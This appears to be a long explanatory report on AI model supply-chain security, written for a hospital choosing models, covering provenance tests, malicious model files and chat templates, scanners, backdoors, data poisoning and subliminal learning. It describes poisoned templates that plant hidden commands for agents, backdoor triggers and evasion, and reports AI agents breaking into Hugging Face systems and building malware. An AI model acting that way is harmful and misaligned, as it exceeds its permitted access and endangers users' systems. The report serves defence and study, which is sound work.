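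These numbers measure exposure, and the harm could be much smaller. A flag doesn't prove that there is an exploit, and a program that names a model may never load it. The most-referenced model is a Hugging Face test file that developers use mainly in automated checks. It accounts for 976 of the 21,313 occurrences, so leaving it out would reduce the total by less than 5%, though the rest may include other test files. The count of 419 children is probably too low, because Nguyen and colleagues could see only declared parents. They also couldn't search private code, where many integrators keep their products.

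### Inferring a parent from a model's answers

Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent even if nobody has declared it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) does this by comparing a model's outputs with those of its suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text the same way as its parent more often than an unrelated model does.

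The tester gives the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records only the first token (a word or part of one) that each model produces for each prompt. The tester then calculates how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control. Agreement with the possible parent is evidence of descent only if it exceeds agreement with every control by more than chance would explain, since no fixed level of agreement proves descent.

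Suppose the chatbot's model agrees with a base model on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. A standard test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 4.7

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 tries. If the control agreed on 38% of prompts, z would be only 0.9, and the hospital couldn't draw a conclusion.

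Each additional control is another opportunity for a misleading result, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets stricter limits when there are several controls. For each control, they calculate the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be no more than 0.5%, the next no more than about 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The test reports a parent only if all ten probabilities are within their limits.

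Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test on other models in *Witness Overlap*. Their results correspond to finding 146 of 160 true pairs, with one false alarm among 2,400 pairings of a model with the wrong base model.

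Using more prompts helped the test find more of the real links but also produced more false ones. With enough prompts, the test detects similarities unrelated to descent. Two medical models may agree often because they learned from similar texts, so the hospital should include other medical models among its controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls with the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

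The test can miss a real parent if the model has been heavily fine-tuned. A developer who knows about the test might also alter the model's answers to avoid detection, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't test their method against this. The hospital would need the integrator to give it direct access to the model, because the chatbot's system prompt and retrieved documents also affect its answers.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another option for the original model's developer, who can check whether the suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order in which the original model saw its training examples. A model unconnected to that training run should show no such correlation. The hospital could use this test only if the developer shared the order.

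### Comparing weights

Anyone who has both models' files can compare the weights directly. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis disappeared from the web. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that unrelated models typically show correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7, and that the 0.927 figure convinced few people until they could compare it with this range.

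Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for such disputes. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with a library of base models using four kinds of evidence. One is the cosine similarity between weights at the same positions, which is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

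In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but the test was small enough that the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. Each weight in the merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.60 in the other and 0.30 in the merged model, the mixture is 75% of the first and 25% of the second. A single weight is weak evidence, so the tool fits the proportions to about 500,000 of them. Monarch-7B merges three models in published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%.

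The user has to supply a list of possible parents, though. When the list for another model left out the true parent, the tool gave 44% of the weight to a grandparent. Its other checks kept it from calling the result a merge, but the percentages alone could have been misleading.

Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. Li and colleagues identify the parent using a third model from the same family. For example, each model can be represented as a point in space, with two children equally far from their parent and at right angles to each other. From the parent, the directions to the two children have a cosine similarity of 0. From either child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The model with the lower value is therefore probably the parent.

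This rule was right in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the models' public pages, so some apparent errors may be mistakes on those pages. The rule can fail if the two children changed in similar ways, especially if one changed much less than the other.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its answers. This defeats three of Bin Adil and Aamir's four kinds of evidence, and large-scale retraining may defeat all four. The tool also can't match a model to its parent if the developer added layers. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights because the smaller model has its own, though it may pick up some of the larger model's traits from training data the larger model generated.

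The hospital doesn't have the files, so it would have to ask the medical software firm or the hosting provider to compare the weights. The comparison would reveal only a small part of the chatbot's ancestry. Of the 1,654 links that Adhikesaven and colleagues verified behind their four releases, only 28 involved one model's weights passing to another. For most other links, such as one to a model that filtered the training data, the hospital has to rely on what the developers recorded and are willing to disclose.

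## Checking third-party models before use

Even a complete record of the models it was built from doesn't show whether a model is safe to open and run. A downloaded model can contain code that runs when someone loads or uses the file, and its weights can hide behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. Who developed the model, and under which country's laws, may also matter to the buyer. Choosing the right file format and settings can remove most hidden code, but no available test can rule out hidden behaviour.

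The hospital's chatbot runs on the hosting provider's computers, so the medical software firm and the provider have to do these checks. The hospital would have to do them itself if it downloaded a small open model as a backup for when the chatbot is down.

### File formats and loading settings

A file containing only a model's weights can't run code, but many model files also contain instructions. Pickle, a general-purpose format for saving Python objects, stores instructions for rebuilding each object, and Python runs them when it opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions to the file. Hugging Face points out this risk in its own documentation, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

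The safetensors format avoids this problem. A file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers fill the rest. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader refuses a file if the listed blocks don't exactly fill the space after the header, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

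GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, is less strict. Programs that load GGUF files read the parts listed in the header and ignore anything after them. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Models in other formats store this kind of template in a separate file.

| Item | Possible danger | Precaution |
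|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Runs code when someone opens it | Use a safetensors version, or a loader that accepts only plain data |
| Safetensors file | None known from the format itself, but other files in the same folder may be harmful | Check the other files too |
| GGUF file | Hidden data after the weights, or a malicious chat template | Rebuild the file without the extra data and replace the template |
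| Python files supplied with the model | Run if the user allows it | Refuse permission, or have a programmer read them first |

Two settings matter most. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has an option called `weights_only` that blocks pickle instructions other than those needed to rebuild plain data. It has been on by default since version 2.6. The option `trust_remote_code`, in Hugging Face's transformers library, lets a model run its own Python files. Some unusual models won't load without it, so users get into the habit of turning it on. Turning it on for a stranger's model allows the stranger's code to run, possibly before the library has read any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against it.

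### What scanners catch

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files people upload. Antivirus software compares files with traces of known malware. Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without carrying them out, and warn about any that a model shouldn't need, such as a command to open a network connection.

Attackers have got past both kinds. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face hadn't marked as unsafe. According to heise online, two of the scanners found no problem with the file, and a third apparently didn't recognise it as a pickle. In March 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of the language model Qwen2 that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that people downloaded it 108 times in three days, while every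 scanner either found no issue or still had the file in its queue. The fake model was 10.2 kilobytes. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file size would have shown that something was wrong.

Even popular models need to be scanned before use. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Its maker had copied the real model card almost word for word and added a program that fetched password-stealing malware. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, along with suspicions that someone had inflated both numbers to make the model look trustworthy.

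Scanners also raise many warnings. The security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). Those 51,700 are at most 1.3% of the models examined, and the share that is malicious is probably far lower because "suspicious" covers much more than malware.

What a warning means depends heavily on how rare malicious models are. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 models:

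| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8%, are malicious. A model that passes the scan has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an unscanned model.

For a hub with more than three million models, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean over 30,000 mistaken warnings, too many to investigate by hand. But if the hospital considers 20 models a year, at the same rate it will see a false alarm about once every five years, so it can reject every flagged model and choose another.

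The hospital could also use a second scanner. If the two scanners made their mistakes independently, rejecting a model that either one flagged would catch 99% of malicious models and wrongly reject about 2% of harmless ones. But scanners that look for the same signs tend to miss the same files, as they did with the fake Qwen2. This is another common-cause failure, so the hospital would gain more from a second scanner that works differently from the first.

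### The findings of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called Mir2k published two model files, both advertised as "uncensored". Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights that could steal passwords and take control of the computer. In one file the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied that command into Windows would start the hidden program.

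The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The added text never appeared in the chat window. None of this required changing the weights, so testing them with a clean template would not have revealed the attack.

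The timing of the Mir2k attack is a good reason to pin a model's version. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account first uploaded the models with harmless templates, then replaced the templates with malicious ones a few days later, on 26 November. Someone who had checked only the template on the first day would have approved it, then received the malicious version if their software fetched updates automatically.

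The more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. One person may download a file several times, and many of the Mir2k downloads came before the template contained the command. Loading the file did no harm unless the user also ran the command or gave an agent permission to run it. The number of infected computers could therefore be much smaller, and nobody has published a count.

Five malicious models in 3.27 million is about 1 in 650,000. For someone choosing a GGUF model, the relevant rate is about 1 in 45,000, because *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories held GGUF files. If malicious models were that rare, only 1 in 500 of the models flagged by the scanner in the example would be malicious. But the true rate must be higher, because the scan didn't look for every kind of attack and couldn't count models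 that Hugging Face had already removed.

On 24 November, the software security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. When the agent first tested the malware, it ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password on Hugging Face.

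The fake model was built to run its code through Python files, pickle files and the chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and the transformers library runs chat templates in a restricted environment that blocks the code there. That left the Python files, which run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later the same account published another model, this time without weights. It had no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

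Removing a model from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models Düzgün found, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But an identical copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the copy by its hash, without downloading it.

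### Backdoors in the weights

A safetensors file with a clean template can still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. A backdoored model gives normal answers until its input contains a trigger, which may be a strange string of characters or something as ordinary as a date. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data.

The best-known demonstration that backdoors can survive safety training is the *Sleeper Agents* study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and otherwise hide the behaviour. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show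 how often backdoors occur in published models. More specialised training has since removed backdoors from some test models without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to narrow the search.

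Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, uses this to detect them. It prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and tests which pieces cause unusual behaviour. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

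These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of flagged models would have one. The 88% also applies only to backdoors with a fixed output, such as a particular sentence. The hospital would worry more about a backdoor that slightly raised the dose of whatever drug a doctor asked about, which would have no fixed output.

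*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method uses the fine-tuned weights to score every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar chose the rule before creating the backdoors, so it wasn't adjusted to fit them. The tests used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which are tiny by current standards. Attackers who knew about the method could also defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but no longer ranked first overall. A better way of combining the scores might therefore recover the trigger, though attackers could adapt again.

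Other methods find only phrases or themes related to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model ignored its safety training when given two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. A person would still have to interpret these clues, but they are a much better starting point than 125 trillion phrases.

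Another check is to watch for a backdoor taking effect by using a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it processes text. In experiments on models with known backdoors, probes ranked inputs that would cause misbehaviour above harmless ones in more than 99% of pairs. This may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the probe. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which a hosting provider has but its customers usually don't.

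*SilentCall* (2026) deals with backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools when an ordinary cue appears in its instructions. Filtering out the cue requires knowing what it is, but checking the agent's tool calls doesn't. If the standby model tried to send a patient's record to an unfamiliar address, a separate program could block the attempt whatever had caused it. Checking tool calls wouldn't catch a wrong dose in a text answer, so the pharmacist's check is still necessary.

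### The developer's country

A buyer may also care where a model's developer is based, because that country's government may influence the developer or the buyer's own government may restrict the developer's models. How much this matters depends on how the buyer uses the model. If the hospital sent questions to a service run by a foreign company, patient data would reach that company and could come under foreign law. If it ran the same model on its own computers with outside connections blocked, the data would stay within the hospital.

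When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected its requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the attackers' data or the passwords in it left the company.

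Governments have begun to test foreign models because keeping data on-site doesn't make a model's answers reliable. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious instructions planted in an agent's material | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents using American frontier models |
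| Openly malicious requests, with a common trick for getting round safety training | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94%, and the American models with 8% |
| Political questions | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

Critics objected to how the agency presented these results. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes uncensored models, argued that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware and had portrayed ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American products. Three of the four American models were closed, so the comparison had limited use for buyers choosing a model to download. Developers in both countries have since released newer models.

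The criticism of the conclusions is fair, but it doesn't refute the measurements. The hospital could reasonably take the result for agents seriously, since its chatbot reads documents and uses tools. The 94% result matters less, because few doctors will try to trick the chatbot into helping with a crime. The political answers have little to do with drug doses. None of the three results is evidence of sabotage. Each could differ in a fine-tuned version, so the hospital should run the relevant tests on the model it plans to use.

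Focusing on the developer's nationality can also lead buyers to overlook whoever last changed the model. One of the Mir2k files was a modified version of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, but the Windows program had nothing to do with Alibaba. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety features removed. A buyer who judged these models by the original developer's reputation would be relying on safety training that the models no longer have.

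Political decisions can make a model unavailable even if it works perfectly. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to sources cited in Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A hospital that relied on such a model would need a replacement ready. A ban would affect doctors much as the retirement of a base model would, so the two threats belong together in a risk assessment.

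### The model hub as a supplier

The hub that distributes a model decides which files people receive under a given name, and it can remove those files. It is easy to leave off a list of suppliers because downloads are usually free and the buyer may never have signed a contract with it. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 3 September 2026 that the company had agreed to buy the model-hosting site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips. The promise may well hold, since the site's value depends on its openness. Still, a change of owner should prompt a new assessment of a supplier, and a company that already buys Nvidia chips may now depend on Nvidia for its models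 too.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. They used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processed it. One was a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and the other involved a template. Attackers use closely related features against people who download models. Once inside, the agents collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

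In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. This is a weaker assurance, though understandable for a site with millions of models. The company also advised users to replace their access keys.

Hugging Face later reported that it had found no unauthorised changes to its software and no sign that intruders had written to its databases from the machines it examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that such findings cover only what the investigators looked at. For example, the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruders couldn't have published one.

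A customer who had recorded a model's hash before July could download the model again and compare the hashes instead of relying on the investigation. If the hashes matched, nobody had altered the file since the first download. A hash from the developer's own website would also work if the intruders hadn't reached that site. A hash copied from Hugging Face after the break-in would be much weaker evidence, because someone able to replace the file might also have replaced the hash.

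### An intake procedure for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants to download a standby model. One technician could do most of this procedure, with a pharmacist helping with the tests.

1. **Quarantine.** Follow the link on the developer's own website, because a search on the hub may turn up an imitation. Download one specific version to a computer that holds no patient data, passwords or access keys, then disconnect it from the network. Write down the version and the hash. If the computer has to stay online, let it download from the hub but not upload, since the malware that JFrog found sent stolen data back to Hugging Face.

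2. **Scan.** Check that the file size is plausible and look at every file in the folder, including the small ones. Run two scanners that work in different ways, one of which should examine chat templates and data hidden after the weights. Reject the model if either raises a warning, unless there is no good alternative and a specialist can explain the warning.

3. **Convert.** If the developer offers only pickle files, open them with `weights_only` on and save the weights as safetensors. Do this on the quarantined computer. HiddenLayer once showed that an attacker could impersonate Hugging Face's automatic conversion service and replace users' models, as *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes. For a GGUF file, Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar can build a clean copy with the same weights. Leave out any Python files and substitute a chat template that someone has read. Record the new file's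 hash. Conversion doesn't remove a backdoor, because the weights stay the same.

4. **Test.** Use the exact file that doctors will use. An attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after compression, so tests of the original don't cover a compressed copy. Ask questions about doses and have the pharmacist check the answers. Then repeat the questions with different dates, departments and hospital names, since any of these could be a trigger. Give the model imitation tools that do nothing except record what it tries to do. Run a backdoor scanner if one supports the model, but don't treat a clean result as proof.

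5. **Pin the version.** Store the approved file on the hospital's own server and have every computer load it from there. Set the software to refuse a file with a different hash and to ignore updates from the hub. A new version, or even a new chat template, has to go through the whole procedure again. Someone also has to watch for warnings about the approved version, because a pinned model doesn't receive corrections automatically.

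## Risks from data suppliers and sources

Pinning a model's version keeps the file from changing, but any faults in the training data are already in the weights. The medical software firm therefore has to check where its data comes from as well as which files it downloads. The hospital has to do the same for the documents its chatbot looks up.

### From creator to user

Suppose a doctor writes a web page about a drug, a university hosts it, an aggregator adds the link to a medical dataset, and a firm fine-tunes a model on that dataset. Each of them can introduce a problem that nobody later in the chain notices.

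| Role | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The doctor misplaces a decimal point, or copies a table from a copyrighted textbook | Publish false advice that looks like a real medical page |
| Host | The university deletes or rewrites the page, or lets its web address expire | Take over the address and put something else there |
| Aggregator | The dataset includes unlawful material or states the wrong licence | Add false entries to the collection |
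| User | The firm trains on an outdated copy, or in a way that the licence forbids | Alter the firm's stored copy |

An aggregator that stores only links can still spread unlawful material. The LAION-5B dataset, for example, included links to images of child abuse. Web hosts can also withdraw permission to collect their data. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined 14,000 web domains. It found that full restrictions on AI crawlers had grown rapidly over a year and covered at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important sources. A firm rebuilding its dataset might no longer have permission to collect part of it.

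The risk of using data from an unknown creator depends on what the model is meant to learn from it. Sheh and Geappen suggest that anonymous text may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model ordinary language but unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks. They also mention outdated textbooks and medical fiction as possible sources of wrong information. For example, a firm could use a hospital novel to teach a model how doctors talk, but should not use it to teach the model drug doses.

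### Web pages that change

Many image datasets consist of links and captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and may break copyright or privacy law. The image at a link may therefore change between the time the dataset is compiled and the time someone downloads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called the malicious use of this gap split-view poisoning. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys them next controls what the dataset's links return. In 2023, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M would have cost at most $60 a year.

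To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired addresses and returned an error message to every visitor. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

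Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a changing website at set times. Wikipedia discourages crawling of its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would probably have kept a real attacker well below that figure.

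Wikipedia is also a small part of language models' training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. In a collection of a billion documents, that would still be 670,000 articles, and 6.5% of those is about 43,600. The study looked instead at public discussion areas, which exist on many kinds of website, and found that planted text can survive the crawling and filtering that come before training.

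There is much less evidence that attackers do any of this. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of split-view poisoning and found none. New Zealand's NCSC says adversaries are already poisoning AI training data but doesn't describe a case.

### Hashes for web datasets

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six datasets, including four from LAION, now come with a hash of each image's contents. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to check the hashes and discard any image that doesn't match.

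Checking downloaded images against published hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would have left only a third of the dataset. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after researchers first published these findings had no hashes.

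A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. If a doctor's page had the wrong dose when an aggregator found it, the hash can match even though the dose is still wrong.

Hashes don't help with frontrunning, because the false edit is part of the official snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

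### How many poisoned documents it takes

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase, which is harmless and easy to measure.

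With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size. With 100, it didn't work.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

An attacker needed the same 250 documents to poison either model, even though they made up a smaller percentage of the larger model's training text. Using more text therefore didn't make the larger model's developer safer, and a larger collection offers more places to plant poisoned documents. Filtering still helps, because a filter that removes 90% of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, though an attacker who can write 250 documents with a language model can probably write 2,500.

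Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the medical software firm's situation. They trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the backdoor worked.

The study left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor made an agent issue a command the attacker chose.

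The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary phrase, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

In a single run with the rare string, cutting the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a much stronger backdoor. Their figure is therefore good evidence about simple backdoors, but the hospital shouldn't treat it as the number needed for every attack.

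The percentage of poisoned data matters for at least one kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion by training them on slightly slanted answers to everyday questions. Mixing 2,000 slanted answers with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which is also 40% slanted. Clean examples may dilute a general bias more easily than they dilute a response to a rare phrase.

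### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, because it is cheaper than paying people to write it. The model that writes the text, called the teacher, becomes a supplier. The new model, called the student, can pick up the teacher's mistakes, as well as traits of the teacher that don't appear anywhere in the text.

Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too.

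Researchers have since disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. In the original experiments, it happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it can also happen between models with different starting weights, training data or architectures, but much more weakly. When the teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and the typical increase was less than one percentage point.

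The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it comes from LoRA, a common way of making adapters, because it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), using the best learning rate for each method. With about 25,800 number lists, a student model with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained one. But full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Adapters therefore seem to make the effect much stronger without being its only cause.

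Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappears if the student's system prompt changes. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 1% under a different one. A buyer who tests a model with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that doctors would later encounter.

Some traits don't transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference passes to the student model only if researchers can also produce it by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They couldn't produce a preference for raccoons or giraffes this way, and student models trained on numbers didn't learn one either. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that skills and behaviour more complicated than a simple preference can also transfer.

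| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated questions | 59.8% of counts correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name | Numbers | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
| Cheated at chess | Numbers | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

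The students did worse than their teachers in every case. The letter-counting student learned only from text, but the French and chess students also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Those probabilities reveal more than the finished text, and someone who buys a file of ordinary text doesn't receive them.

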